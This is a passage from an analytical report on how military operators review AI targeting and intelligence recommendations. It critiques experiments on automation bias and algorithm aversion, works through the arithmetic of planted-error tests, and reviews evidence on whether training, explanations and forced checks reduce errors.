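Some plans leave far less time for review. Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, with a targeting cell of roughly 20 people, matched the performance of an Iraq war cell with more than 2,000. Army leaders hope that firing units can use Maven to make 1,000 good decisions in one hour. If 20 people divided the review of those decisions evenly, they would have 72 seconds for each one.

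The value of d falls when reviewers have less time. Lijo borrows a formula from search theory in which the chance of finding an error within t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/k), where k is the average time it takes to find one. If d is 0.8 at 12 minutes, k is about 7.5 minutes and d at 72 seconds is only about 0.15. If 50 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, reviewers would catch about 40 of them with 12 minutes for each recommendation, but only about 7 with 72 seconds.

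Reviewers can catch more errors by choosing what to check. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* shows that when each check takes the same resources and the total is fixed, those that reduce error most should come first. Suppose 200 of the recommendations rest on old or single-source reports, and these contain 40 of the 50 errors. If the cell spends the whole hour on those 200, each gets six minutes and the reviewers catch about 22 errors. That is three times as many, but 28 bad recommendations still go through, including 10 that nobody checked. To catch most of the errors, the headquarters would have to accept fewer recommendations per hour or find more reviewers.

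### Two error rates

An examiner can test an operator's judgement about when to check a message by mixing known false messages with true ones and recording which ones the operator accepts. The operator should have realistic means of checking, but too little time to check every message.

The test measures the false acceptance rate, which is the share of false messages the operator accepts, and the false rejection rate, which is the share of true messages the operator rejects. A standard needs limits on both, because an operator can achieve a false acceptance rate of zero by rejecting every message. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that civilian work tests must measure both whether people catch AI errors and whether they leave correct output alone.

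One overall accuracy figure can conceal the difference. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) gives the example of two forensic analysts whose results look identical although they demand different amounts of evidence. Here are two imaginary operators who each judge 200 messages:

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| False messages accepted | 3 of 60 (5%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| True messages rejected | 28 of 140 (20%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
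| Right overall | 169 of 200 | 169 of 200 |

Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people pick signals out of noise, separates two causes of such results. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell false messages from true ones, and the threshold is how much doubt it takes before they reject a message. By the formula Peh and colleagues use, A's sensitivity is about 2.5 and B's is 1.9, where zero would mean guessing. A also needs less doubt to reject a message.

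B may still be the better choice for some posts. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 messages in the field are false, and accepting one does 1,000 units of harm. If rejecting a true message does 400 units, A's mistakes do about twice as much harm as B's, because A rejects 190 true messages. If rejecting a true message does only 50 units, B's mistakes do nearly twice as much harm as A's. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) shows that the best threshold generally depends on how common the target is, on sensitivity, and on the value of each outcome. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a leaning towards acceptance improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can worsen them when it is less accurate.

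A force should therefore set the two limits separately for each role. It should also tell operators which kind of mistake is worse in their role, since A could probably learn to be less suspicious more easily than B could learn to see what they are missing.

### How many planted errors a test needs

If an operator's false acceptance rate is r, the probability of accepting none of n planted errors is (1 − r)^n. For r = 5% and n = 59, this is just under 5%, so when an operator accepts none of 59 planted errors, an examiner can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. If the operator accepts none of 20, the examiner can only say with the same confidence that the rate is below about 14%. Dividing three by the number of planted errors gives a quick approximation of these upper bounds. Peh and colleagues use the same bounds to work out how often an AI could pass a test item without human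 help.

The same arithmetic applies to deciding when to stop checking a machine. In the original fuel example, the call stops being worthwhile once fewer than 1 in 80 figures are wrong. To establish that with 95% confidence, somebody would have to audit 239 figures and find no errors.

A test that allows no mistakes fails many good operators. Someone who accepts only 2% of false messages has about a 30% chance of catching all 59 planted errors. Allowing one mistake raises the number of planted errors needed to 93, and this person's chance of passing to 44%. Short tests with retakes pass too many weak operators. Someone who accepts 10% of false messages has a 12% chance of catching all 20 planted errors in one attempt, but a 32% chance of doing so at least once in three. A unit under pressure to fill its posts could qualify quite a few such people by allowing retakes.

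Pooling results across a unit does not show how reliable each operator is. If 20 operators face three planted errors each and accept none, the unit's average rate of accepting errors is probably below 5%. For any one operator, rejecting all three shows only that the rate is below about 63%.

The main practical obstacle is the length of the test. If 5% of the test messages were false, as in the fuel example, an operator would have to judge 1,180 messages to see 59 false ones. At 12 minutes each, that would take 236 hours. Putting the 59 false messages in a set of 200 would cut the time to 40 hours, which an instructor could spread over several exercises. But operators who see a false message every few minutes soon learn to expect them, and may be far more alert in the test than on a quiet night when nearly every message is true. The headquarters can reduce this difference by planting occasional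 false messages in routine work.

### How a test differs from combat

The 95% figure applies only to errors like the ones planted. Peh and colleagues note that performance on one task only weakly predicts performance on another, and that questions about the same material should count as a single unit. Spotting 59 wrong vehicle labels from one drone flight is therefore much weaker evidence of an operator's skill than 59 independent detections would be, and it shows nothing about translations. Test messages also lose their value once candidates share them. Each retest after a software update needs new planted errors that match the new version's mistakes.

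Each planted error must also come with a clue that the operator could use to detect it, such as the date on a stale report. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes whether the relevant cues are accessible from whether the person notices them.

No examiner can reproduce fear, several nights without sleep, or an enemy who studies what the operators tend to believe. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) calls for more research on trust under operational conditions. Until such results exist for a given post, nobody knows how far an operator's error rates will rise in combat. This makes a pass less reliable than a fail. An operator who accepts none of 59 false messages in a quiet room may still accept many under fire, but one who accepts 15 of them is unlikely to do better in combat.

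## Experiments on how soldiers and officers respond to machine advice

Warnings that soldiers will approve whatever a machine suggests are far more common than experiments that test whether they do. Four recent experiments did so with cadets in the United States and Australia, Israeli military personnel, and senior American officers. The researchers found no widespread blind obedience in any of the four. But they measured different things, and only the two experiments with cadets are known to have had right answers that decisions could be scored against.

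### Identifying aircraft before and after advice

The American cadets did a task that two of the researchers had already given to civilians. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants decided whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's, using features such as the shape of the wing tip and tail. They practiced on five pictures with feedback, then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten more.

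On most of the ten tasks, participants gave a first answer, received a recommendation, and could then change their answer. The adviser was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The researchers described the adviser as having undergone "extensive testing and training" or as still undergoing it. In one of the nine conditions, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of it into an index. Their main result was that people in the middle of the index changed their answers after AI advice most often, 25% of the time, compared with about 20% at the bottom and 16% at the top. They explain this by the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If this explanation is right, a short introduction to AI could make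 some operators more credulous.

However, the top of the curve is based on few people, because only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly. Changing an answer can also be correct, as when someone misidentifies an aircraft and then accepts a correct recommendation. An appendix to the study separates good changes from bad ones, and in that analysis more background in AI clearly helped. Among people who had done badly in practice, accuracy in using the AI's advice rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as background increased.

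In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the task at West Point in May 2025. They emailed 529 cadets taking a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 completed the survey for a bonus of 0.1% of the course marks. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier civilian sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The cadets resisted bad advice better than the civilians did. On the five easier pictures, where a careful person could check the recommendation by eye, Kahn and colleagues found that cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for civilians. A second analysis covered only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for practice scores, background in AI, trust in AI, age and sex. The adjusted rates were 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2%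 for civilians (15.0% to 21.3%).

Cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers had described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when they had not (4.6%). Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference to them. The young civilians barely responded to either how well tested the adviser was said to be or whether it was a human or an AI. The paper's summary statistics give switching rates about twice as high as its text does, so the difference between the cadets' two rates is more reliable than the exact figures.

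The cadets were responding to a claim about the adviser's quality, although their behavior looks like calibrated reliance. The researchers decided at random whether each recommendation was right, so an "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than an untested one. In a headquarters, such a claim might come from the company that sold the software.

### What the cadet percentages count

The gap between 3.9% and 8.3% comes mostly from the denominators. The 236 cadets each saw five easy pictures, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, which gives about 524 easy trials with AI advice. The paper's total is 516. The 3.9% is therefore 20 errors out of practically all of these trials, including the half in which the advice was right and could not mislead anyone. Dividing by the wrong-advice trials alone gives about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians. These rates are very close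 to the adjusted figures and are the better ones to quote.

The same problem affects the paper's figures for algorithm aversion, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians. Kahn and colleagues say they counted people who rejected correct advice that contradicted their first answer. But advice that is right at random half the time will contradict half of a person's first answers, regardless of skill. Keeping only the trials where the advice contradicted the first answer would have left about 260 for the cadets, not 516.

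The count of rejections is also too high. Cadets received correct advice in about 258 trials. Even if they had only been guessing, they would have started with the wrong answer in about 129 of those, yet the paper reports 229 rejections. At least 100 of the supposedly averse responses must therefore have come from cadets who already had the right answer, saw that the AI's advice matched it, and kept it.

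We can make a rough recount if we assume that right and wrong advice were equally common and that people were as accurate on these pictures as in practice, where cadets scored 77% and civilians 52%.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easy trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer after wrong advice | 20 of about 258 (8%) | 143 of about 796 (18%) |
| Counted as "aversion" in the paper | 229 | 718 |
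| Probably right from the start | about 199 | about 414 |
| Probably rejected correct advice that contradicted them | about 30 of 59 (51%) | about 304 of 382 (80%) |

By this recount, the cadets accepted good corrections more readily than the civilians did, whereas Kahn and colleagues conclude that the two groups were equally averse. The cadets' 51% depends heavily on how accurate they were under time pressure, and would be about two-thirds if their accuracy had fallen to 65%. Only the trial-by-trial data could settle the figure. But 44% is not the rate at which cadets rejected good advice, so it does not support the claim that military education leaves aversion unchanged.

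The cadets' advantage with wrong advice is better supported, though its cause is unclear. A score of 52% on a two-way choice is barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by following the AI. Many of the civilians may have followed it more because they doubted their own judgment than because they trusted the machine. Adjusting for practice scores removes only part of this difference, because five pictures are a poor measure of skill. Someone guessing has an even chance of getting at least three right.

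The two samples were also collected three years apart. The civilians took part in 2022, before chatbots came into common use. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising a wing shape does not depend on knowing about technology, which is reasonable. They also argue that the average person's understanding of AI has changed little, but this is doubtful because they attribute part of the cadets' stronger AI background to those three years. The samples differed in nationality as well. The civilians came from nine countries, with an average of 78 people from each.

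Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training, including what West Point teaches about AI, made them better calibrated, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Their regression gives little support to the AI part of this explanation, since neither background in AI nor trust in it predicted who followed wrong advice. Cadets may have done better because of their education, because they tried harder, or because the academy selects people who are good at such tasks.

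A commander would also want to know how often people accept false messages overall. The paper's measure of automation bias counts only people who switched from a right answer to a wrong one after the machine's advice. It leaves out people who were already wrong and received wrong advice that agreed with them, although they also accepted a false message. If cadets started wrong 23% of the time, their false acceptance rate, as a planted-error test would measure it, was about 31%, not 8%. The AI caused only the smaller part of those errors, but both kinds could expose a pilot to friendly fire.

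### Deciding whether to shoot

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues gave Australian cadets a decision with a clearer military consequence. In August and September 2024, 81 trainee officers each played a gunner operating a remote weapon from a shelter 500 metres from a checkpoint. On the screen, a stranger approached the gunner's colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. The stranger carried a rifle or a camera in one series of clips, and a gun or a phone in the other. Civilians in the area also carried weapons, so the gunner could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. The researchers scored shooting as correct when the stranger produced a weapon and holding fire as correct otherwise.

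Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. A third of the clips had correct labels on the objects, a third had wrong labels and a third had none. The labels imitated those of Athena AI, a commercial product that identifies objects in video.

The labels made no statistically significant difference. The first group of 54 cadets decided correctly in 78.6% of clips with correct labels, 78.2% with none and 75.9% with wrong ones. The researchers suspected that the picture had been so clear that nobody needed the labels, so they darkened and blurred the video for a second group of 27. Scores fell, but the cadets did best with wrong labels (72.2%), followed by correct labels (69.4%) and no labels (66.7%). (The report attributes these figures to one series of clips, but they average out to its overall scores for both.)

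The experiment found no significant difference, but it was too small to rule out a sizeable one. The second group made only 108 decisions with each type of label. Even if every decision were independent, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy between correct and wrong labels would be about 12 percentage points. Correct labels could have raised accuracy by nearly 10 points over wrong ones without the experiment detecting it. The same calculation gives a margin of about 8 points for the first group.

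Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, consider why the cadets might have ignored the labels. The briefing had warned them that labels could be wrong, and people tend to trust their own eyes over an unfamiliar tool. Some cadets also found the clips slow, so they had time to look for themselves and needed less help. In the questionnaire afterwards, many said they had stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake.

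The questionnaire results also give reason to be cautious about self-reports. With blurred video, cadets reported that correct labels had helped them in 37.7% of cases and that wrong labels had hurt them in 45.2%, but their scores show neither effect. They remained confident when they were wrong, and they were more confident with blurred video than with clear video.

The report also seems to misread its figures on shooting. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues write that cadets hesitated to pull the trigger. They base this on decisions made with clear video, where cadets were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and only 68.9% when they should have shot. Half the clips showed a weapon, so those rates would give an overall score of 82.5%, but the actual score was 77.6%.

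The numbers do fit if they describe the decisions the cadets made. On that reading, 96.1% of their decisions to hold fire were right, and 68.9% of their decisions to shoot were. They would then have fired in about 68% of clips, although only about half of the strangers had a weapon. They would have shot nearly everyone who was armed and about 40% of those who were not. With blurred video, they would have shot about half of the unarmed people. The researchers' statistical model is consistent with this reading, giving a 94% chance of a correct decision when a stranger in military clothing carried a rifle and 32% when the same stranger carried the camera.

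The researchers chose a camera with an unusual shape because soldiers do meet unfamiliar objects. A correct label ought to help most with such objects. The published models estimate a single effect of labels for armed and unarmed strangers together, so they cannot show whether correct labels prevented any shootings of people holding the camera. Reanalysing only the clips with the camera would be more useful than the overall result, because shooting a photographer is the mistake this kind of software is meant to prevent.

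### Advice that is right half the time

In both cadet experiments, the machine's advice was as likely to be wrong as right. With only two possible answers, such advice is no more informative than a coin toss, so calibrated reliance meant ignoring it. The Australian cadets who gave up on the labels after the first mistake were right to distrust them. The American cadets had more reason to rely on the advice, because the researchers had told them that some advisers were thoroughly tested.

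Researchers use advisers that are often wrong because they need enough wrong advice to measure its effect. If the AI at West Point had been wrong only 5% of the time, the 516 trials would have contained about 26 wrong recommendations. At the same error rate, the cadets would have made two errors on those, far too few to compare with another group's. The researchers would have needed about ten times as many trials to get the same number of wrong recommendations as in the actual experiment.

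People probably behave differently with an accurate machine. In a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera report that people made significantly more automation bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. An analyst whose software has been right 95 times in 100 has had little reason to doubt it. Experiments with unreliable advisers may therefore underestimate automation bias among users of the systems that armed forces most want to buy.

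People can probably also resist bad advice more easily if they have to give their own answer before seeing it. The West Point cadets had to answer before they saw the recommendation. An analyst using Maven may see the yellow box and the vehicle at the same moment, and may therefore never form an independent opinion. The Australian clips, in which labels appeared on the video itself, were closer to what a Maven user sees.

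As Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, neither team measured the other half of automation bias, failing to notice what the machine did not flag. When their participants received no recommendation, they gave only one answer, so there was nothing to compare it with.

### Approving a strike

The largest experiments took place in Israel. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, which the security writer Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy civilian harm.

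In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. Shereshevsky writes that more detailed information eliminated the gap, but the abstract says only that explanations reduced the aversion. The team found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

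The study still deserves attention because it tested a large number of military personnel on a realistic targeting screen. Many legal scholars have assumed that such personnel defer to the machine, and Shereshevsky is right that this assumption has often lacked evidence.

But approval rates alone cannot show whether people made errors. University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the project's plan to find out whether personnel would defer more to intelligence from AI or from human analysts. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's account mentions any proposed strikes that a competent officer should have refused.

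Without strikes known to be sound or unsound, the same gap in approval rates can mean opposite things. Suppose, for illustration, that participants approved 80% of the strikes proposed by humans and 60% of those proposed by the software. If 80% of both sets were sound, participants approved too few of the software's proposals. If 60% of both were sound, they treated the software about right overall but trusted their colleagues too much. If only 40% of the software's proposals were sound, they showed automation bias, even though they approved the humans' proposals more often. The finding of "no automation bias" therefore seems to mean that participants did not prefer the machine to a human. They may still have relied on the machine more than they should have.

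The larger gap at high levels of civilian harm also has a simpler explanation than a special fear of machines. Let p be the chance that the target is real, V the military value of hitting a real target, and C the expected harm to civilians, which is the same whether or not the target is real. If V and C can be measured on the same scale, an officer should approve the strike only if p × V is greater than C, so p must exceed C / V.

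An officer might believe that human analysts are right 90% of the time and the software 85%. If C is half of V, the required probability is 50%, and the officer approves both proposals. If C is seven-eighths of V, the required probability is 87.5%, and the officer approves only the human's proposal. The same small difference in believed accuracy therefore produces no gap in approval when harm is low and a large gap when harm is high. Whether the officer's caution is a mistake depends on how accurate the software is.

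The result on explanations raises similar questions. A commenter on Schneier's post who cites the paper's figures says that the second experiment added explanatory data, with three pieces of source data in each scenario. If the first experiment had no such data, comparing less information with more means comparing two experiments, and other differences between them, such as who took part and when, could account for some of the change.

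It also matters whether the gap closed because participants approved more of the software's strikes or fewer of the strikes that humans proposed. Even the first outcome is good only if the extra approvals were sound, because an explanation can make people readier to accept advice without making them better at judging it. Encouragingly, according to the abstract, explanations led to more thoughtful evaluations. A stronger test would include some proposals with a visible fault in the source data, such as a three-week-old phone intercept, and check whether participants refused them more often.

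The same reader reports that men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. This suggests that approval partly reflects willingness to use force, so two officers could read the same intelligence equally well and still give different answers.

Survey respondents also answered in calmer conditions than a war, without hundreds of targets waiting, so the results do not contradict reports of very fast approvals in Gaza. Even real caution about machines may do little to limit the number of strikes. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day. With the invented approval rates above, approved strikes would rise from 80 a year to almost 11,000.

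### What senior officers say they trust

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked officers directly about their trust in AI. In October 2023, students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges took part in a choice experiment, in which a researcher randomly varies several features of a case to see which ones change people's answers. Most of the students were between 36 and 55 years old, and the American armed forces draw their generals and admirals from officers like them.

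The officers read about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology against an enemy of similar strength. Lushenko varied nine features, including the technology's purpose and precision, the degree of human control, the number of civilian casualties and the rules governing the technology. Each officer read nine versions and rated their trust after each one, from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). Officers also rated one scenario both before and after these nine and gave the same answer 87% of the time, so they were not answering carelessly.

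Precision had one of the clearest effects on trust. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, on which average trust rose from 0.59 for moderate precision to 0.62 for substantial precision and 0.70 for maximum precision. On the original scale, it rose from about 3.4 to 3.8. Officers trusted AI more for gathering intelligence (0.68) and for protection (0.66) than for strikes. They also preferred technology that left a person some control, contributed more to the mission and operated under international regulation.

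These preferences seem sensible, but the officers had information that an operator usually lacks. Lushenko told them how precise the system was, while an analyst looking at a doubtful label has to estimate the system's precision, often in conditions where nobody has tested it. Before giving their ratings, the officers also knew how many civilians had died and whether the mission had succeeded, so any who trusted a system because it did well in the scenario were judging partly by the outcome.

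The effect of regulation is harder to interpret. Lushenko varied it separately from precision, so a system under international rules was no more accurate in the scenario than an unregulated one. Officers may have assumed that regulated systems undergo better testing. Lushenko also suggests, before presenting the results, that broad oversight may help spread responsibility when civilians die, and trust based on that would not reflect a judgment of the system's accuracy.

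Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. The officers rated their attitude toward the system but did not decide whether to use it, so the ratings cannot show how often they would have followed the system when it was wrong.

The article presents its results as evidence about strategic decisions, the kind leaders make when debating whether to use force. The scenario does not really fit, because it concerns a technology on a ground, air or space platform. Brookings' *Trust but verify*, which appears to describe the same experiment, says it tested willingness to work with AI "on the battlefield". Lushenko argues that senior officers probably apply similar standards at every level of war. That may be true, but a general who would trust an accurate drone might still reject a language model's advice on how to end a war.

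### Trust, approval and error

One officer could score differently on each of these measures. She might say she distrusts AI in strikes and approve fewer of its proposals than a colleague does, yet still miss a wrong label on a dark picture. In the Australian experiment, cadets' reports of how the labels affected them did not match their scores. A competence standard therefore has to be based on errors, which stated trust and approval rates do not measure.

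The experiments agree most on the effect of information about a system's quality. West Point cadets changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. War-college officers had more trust in more precise systems. Israeli personnel treated the software more like a human analyst when they had more detail to judge by. Forces can therefore influence how much their people rely on a machine by telling them how good it is. This information needs to be accurate, because the West Point cadets responded to an empty claim.

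The studies disagree about whether military people discount advice because it comes from a machine. The Israelis did, but the West Point cadets followed human and AI advisers at almost the same rate. In the nine-country study, civilians followed a well-tested human more often than a well-tested AI, but an untested AI more often than an untested human. The most obvious explanation is that the stakes differed. No one dies in the survey scenario when an aircraft is misidentified, while the Israelis were considering strikes that would harm civilians. The war-college officers' lower trust in AI for strikes fits this explanation.

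But the tasks also differed in that the cadets compared advice with an answer they had already given, while the Israelis judged a proposal that someone else had made. A researcher could separate the two explanations by varying the stakes and the order of events within one experiment.

None of these experiments followed people through months of work with the same tool. The West Point cadets saw 10 pictures, and the Australians saw 12 clips. A Maven analyst may see thousands of correct labels before an important one is wrong, and by then may have stopped checking carefully. Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with sergeants and mid-career officers, who would be more like the people who do this work. A force could adapt the West Point task for its own analysts, with images from their system and errors planted at a realistic rate. It should record each analyst's answer before and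 after the advice to distinguish those who resisted a wrong label from those who followed it and those who had already made the same mistake.

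## Whether training, explanations and required checks reduce errors

A force can try to reduce automation errors by teaching people about AI, letting them practise with a system's failures, making the system explain its advice, or requiring a check before anyone acts. To test a remedy, researchers have to give it to some people, withhold it from similar people, and compare their errors. Comparing people who already differ isn't enough. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, the people who knew most about AI used its advice best, but they may also have been more careful, so teaching others the same facts might not have the same effect.

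Romeo and Conti's *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025), the broadest recent review, draws on both kinds of evidence. It covers 35 studies with 19,774 participants, nearly half of whom came from Horowitz and Kahn's survey. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations often fail to improve decisions and that the most promising approach is getting people to put more effort into verification.

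They also conclude that understanding AI reduces automation bias, but the two studies they cite support this only weakly. One is Horowitz and Kahn's comparison. In the other, Kupfer and colleagues (2023) warned some participants choosing between job candidates that the AI might make errors, and those participants checked its recommendations more thoroughly. A warning about one tool is much narrower than an education in AI.

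### General education about AI

Experiments on general education about AI give mixed results. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly chose some final-year school pupils to read a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails. All the pupils then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's advice, which was wrong half the time. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions, and reading the text did not reduce that share.

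A longer course with practical exercises did better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop and tested them two days later on six science problems. Half the questions suggested for pupils to ask the chatbot left out important information and tended to produce vague or incomplete answers. Pupils from the workshop used 51.5% of these poor questions, compared with 66.7% in the control group. After using one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the control group. They were also better at telling good answers from poor ones.

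However, the researchers assigned whole classes by timetable, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. If the less motivated pupils were the ones who missed it, the workshop would look more effective than it was. The workshop did not cover verifying facts against outside sources, which is the skill a military operator needs most.

Higher scores for AI knowledge don't guarantee better resistance to persuasion by AI either. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who role-played the training of a language model scored higher on an AI literacy scale than a control group (55.2 against 51.4). The two groups barely differed on the items about recognising persuasion by AI.

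Trained doctors can still be misled by faulty AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the cases where they were planted, the drop in those cases was about 28 points. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have prevented an even larger drop.

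### Practice with a particular system's failures

People tend to check a machine less when it is consistently accurate. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more of an aid's failures when it was less reliable. Even then, they detected fewer than people working without the aid. This creates a problem for training, because users of a more reliable machine get fewer reminders in normal work that it can fail.

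Researchers in Berlin tested whether deliberate failures could provide that reminder. Engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system while doing two other tasks. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm and proposed a diagnosis, which the students could check against the raw data.

In Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, all 24 participants were told that the aid could fail, but only half saw it fail during practice, when it raised no alarm for two of ten faults. When the aid first missed a fault in the main session, 80% of those who had only been warned missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had practised with missed alarms. At the second missed alarm, the figures were 22% and 18%, so those who had only been warned had learned about as much from one real failure as the others had from practice.

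The lesson did not carry over to false diagnoses. When the aid later gave one, 74% of participants accepted it, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier Berlin experiment, which Bahner and colleagues describe, practice with false diagnoses made people check diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them watch more closely for faults that triggered no alarm. An analyst who has practised finding vehicles that the software left unmarked may therefore still accept a wrong label on a marked one.

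Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, ran a larger experiment with 88 students. Half met a false diagnosis at the start of the session. Everyone then received 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a false one. The number who accepted that last diagnosis was as follows:

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
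| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, seeing an earlier failure cut acceptance from 20.4% to 4.5%, but nearly all of the difference comes from the short sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, which took about two hours, the groups differed by one person. These numbers are too small to show that the protection had faded, but they are little reason to believe it lasts for months. More encouragingly, people who had seen a failure checked more of the relevant data throughout than those who had not (97.4% against 92.0%).

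The longer run of correct diagnoses did not make people more likely to accept the false one. This counts against the idea that every correct answer makes people a little more careless, although a run of 20 is very short compared with what a Maven analyst sees.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, states that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The Berlin results support the claim about instructions, since both experiments included warnings and many people still made errors. Practice with failures reduced some errors without eliminating them, so training can help even if it cannot prevent the bias.

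Training should therefore include every important kind of failure, and trainees should sometimes meet one after a long run of correct messages. One bad experience may not protect people for long, which is another reason to plant errors in routine work. However, planted errors will make the machine seem less reliable than it is. If an operator handles 50 messages a shift and 1 in 200 is wrong, adding one planted error per shift raises the apparent error rate to about 1 in 40. Supervisors should reveal each planted error afterwards and tell operators the real rate.

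Trainers also need to watch for algorithm aversion. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Nourani and colleagues (2022) in which people who first saw a system's weaknesses made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do.

### Explanations and confidence scores

Experiments that measured errors give little evidence that explanations reduce them. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) varied how much of an AI's reasoning people saw, using an AI that was right 75% of the time. Between two of the conditions, people followed correct advice more often (77.4% of the time, up from 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4%, down from 43.8%). The fall in overrides was not statistically significant, and the study found no sign that richer displays helped people tell good advice from bad.

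Even if overriding wrong advice always led to the right answer, people in those two conditions would have been right about 62% and 67% of the time. They would have done better by accepting all of the machine's advice. The richer display helped somewhat, but only by making people defer more to a machine that was better at the task than they were. With a less accurate machine, the same display could do harm.

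A persuasive explanation format can be worse than a plain one. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) examined cases in which the AI disagreed with a person's first answer. When the AI was wrong, people without AI experience who saw written explanations switched to its answer 73.3% of the time. When the AI was right and the person was wrong, people without AI experience switched only 51.0% of the time across all formats. Bar charts misled people with AI experience most often, 59.0% of the time.

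Medical studies in Romeo and Conti's review add to the doubts about the Israeli finding on explanations. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists heatmaps showing which parts of a breast scan had influenced the AI. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the AI was right, and tended to encourage overdiagnosis when it was wrong. Naiseh and colleagues (2023) tested four kinds of explanation with people screening chemotherapy prescriptions, and none significantly improved the detection of wrong recommendations.

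Some displays seem to help. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises research in which explanations increased trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, whereas cited sources made people more likely to accept correct ones and less likely to accept incorrect ones. A source gives the reader something to check, which is another reason to link map entries to the original reports. The paper also reports that expressions of uncertainty can reduce overreliance, depending on the wording.

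Confidence signals also helped doctors in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. All 72 doctors had AI training, and three of the six recommendations they saw contained serious planted errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a confidence score and traffic light based on ratings from three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

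The trial tested both signals together, so it cannot show which one helped. The result may also overstate the traffic light's benefit, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves and the other models had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. Models often share naturally occurring errors, as Kohli's nine judges showed, and the traffic light could then turn green for a false message.

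### Procedures that force a check

The best evidence for forced checks comes from an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), as reported by Romeo and Conti. In it, 199 people chose substitute food ingredients with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some saw the AI's advice with an explanation or a statement of uncertainty. Others had to ask for the advice, wait for it, or decide before seeing it. The second group accepted wrong advice less often, and the two groups did equally well when the advice was right.

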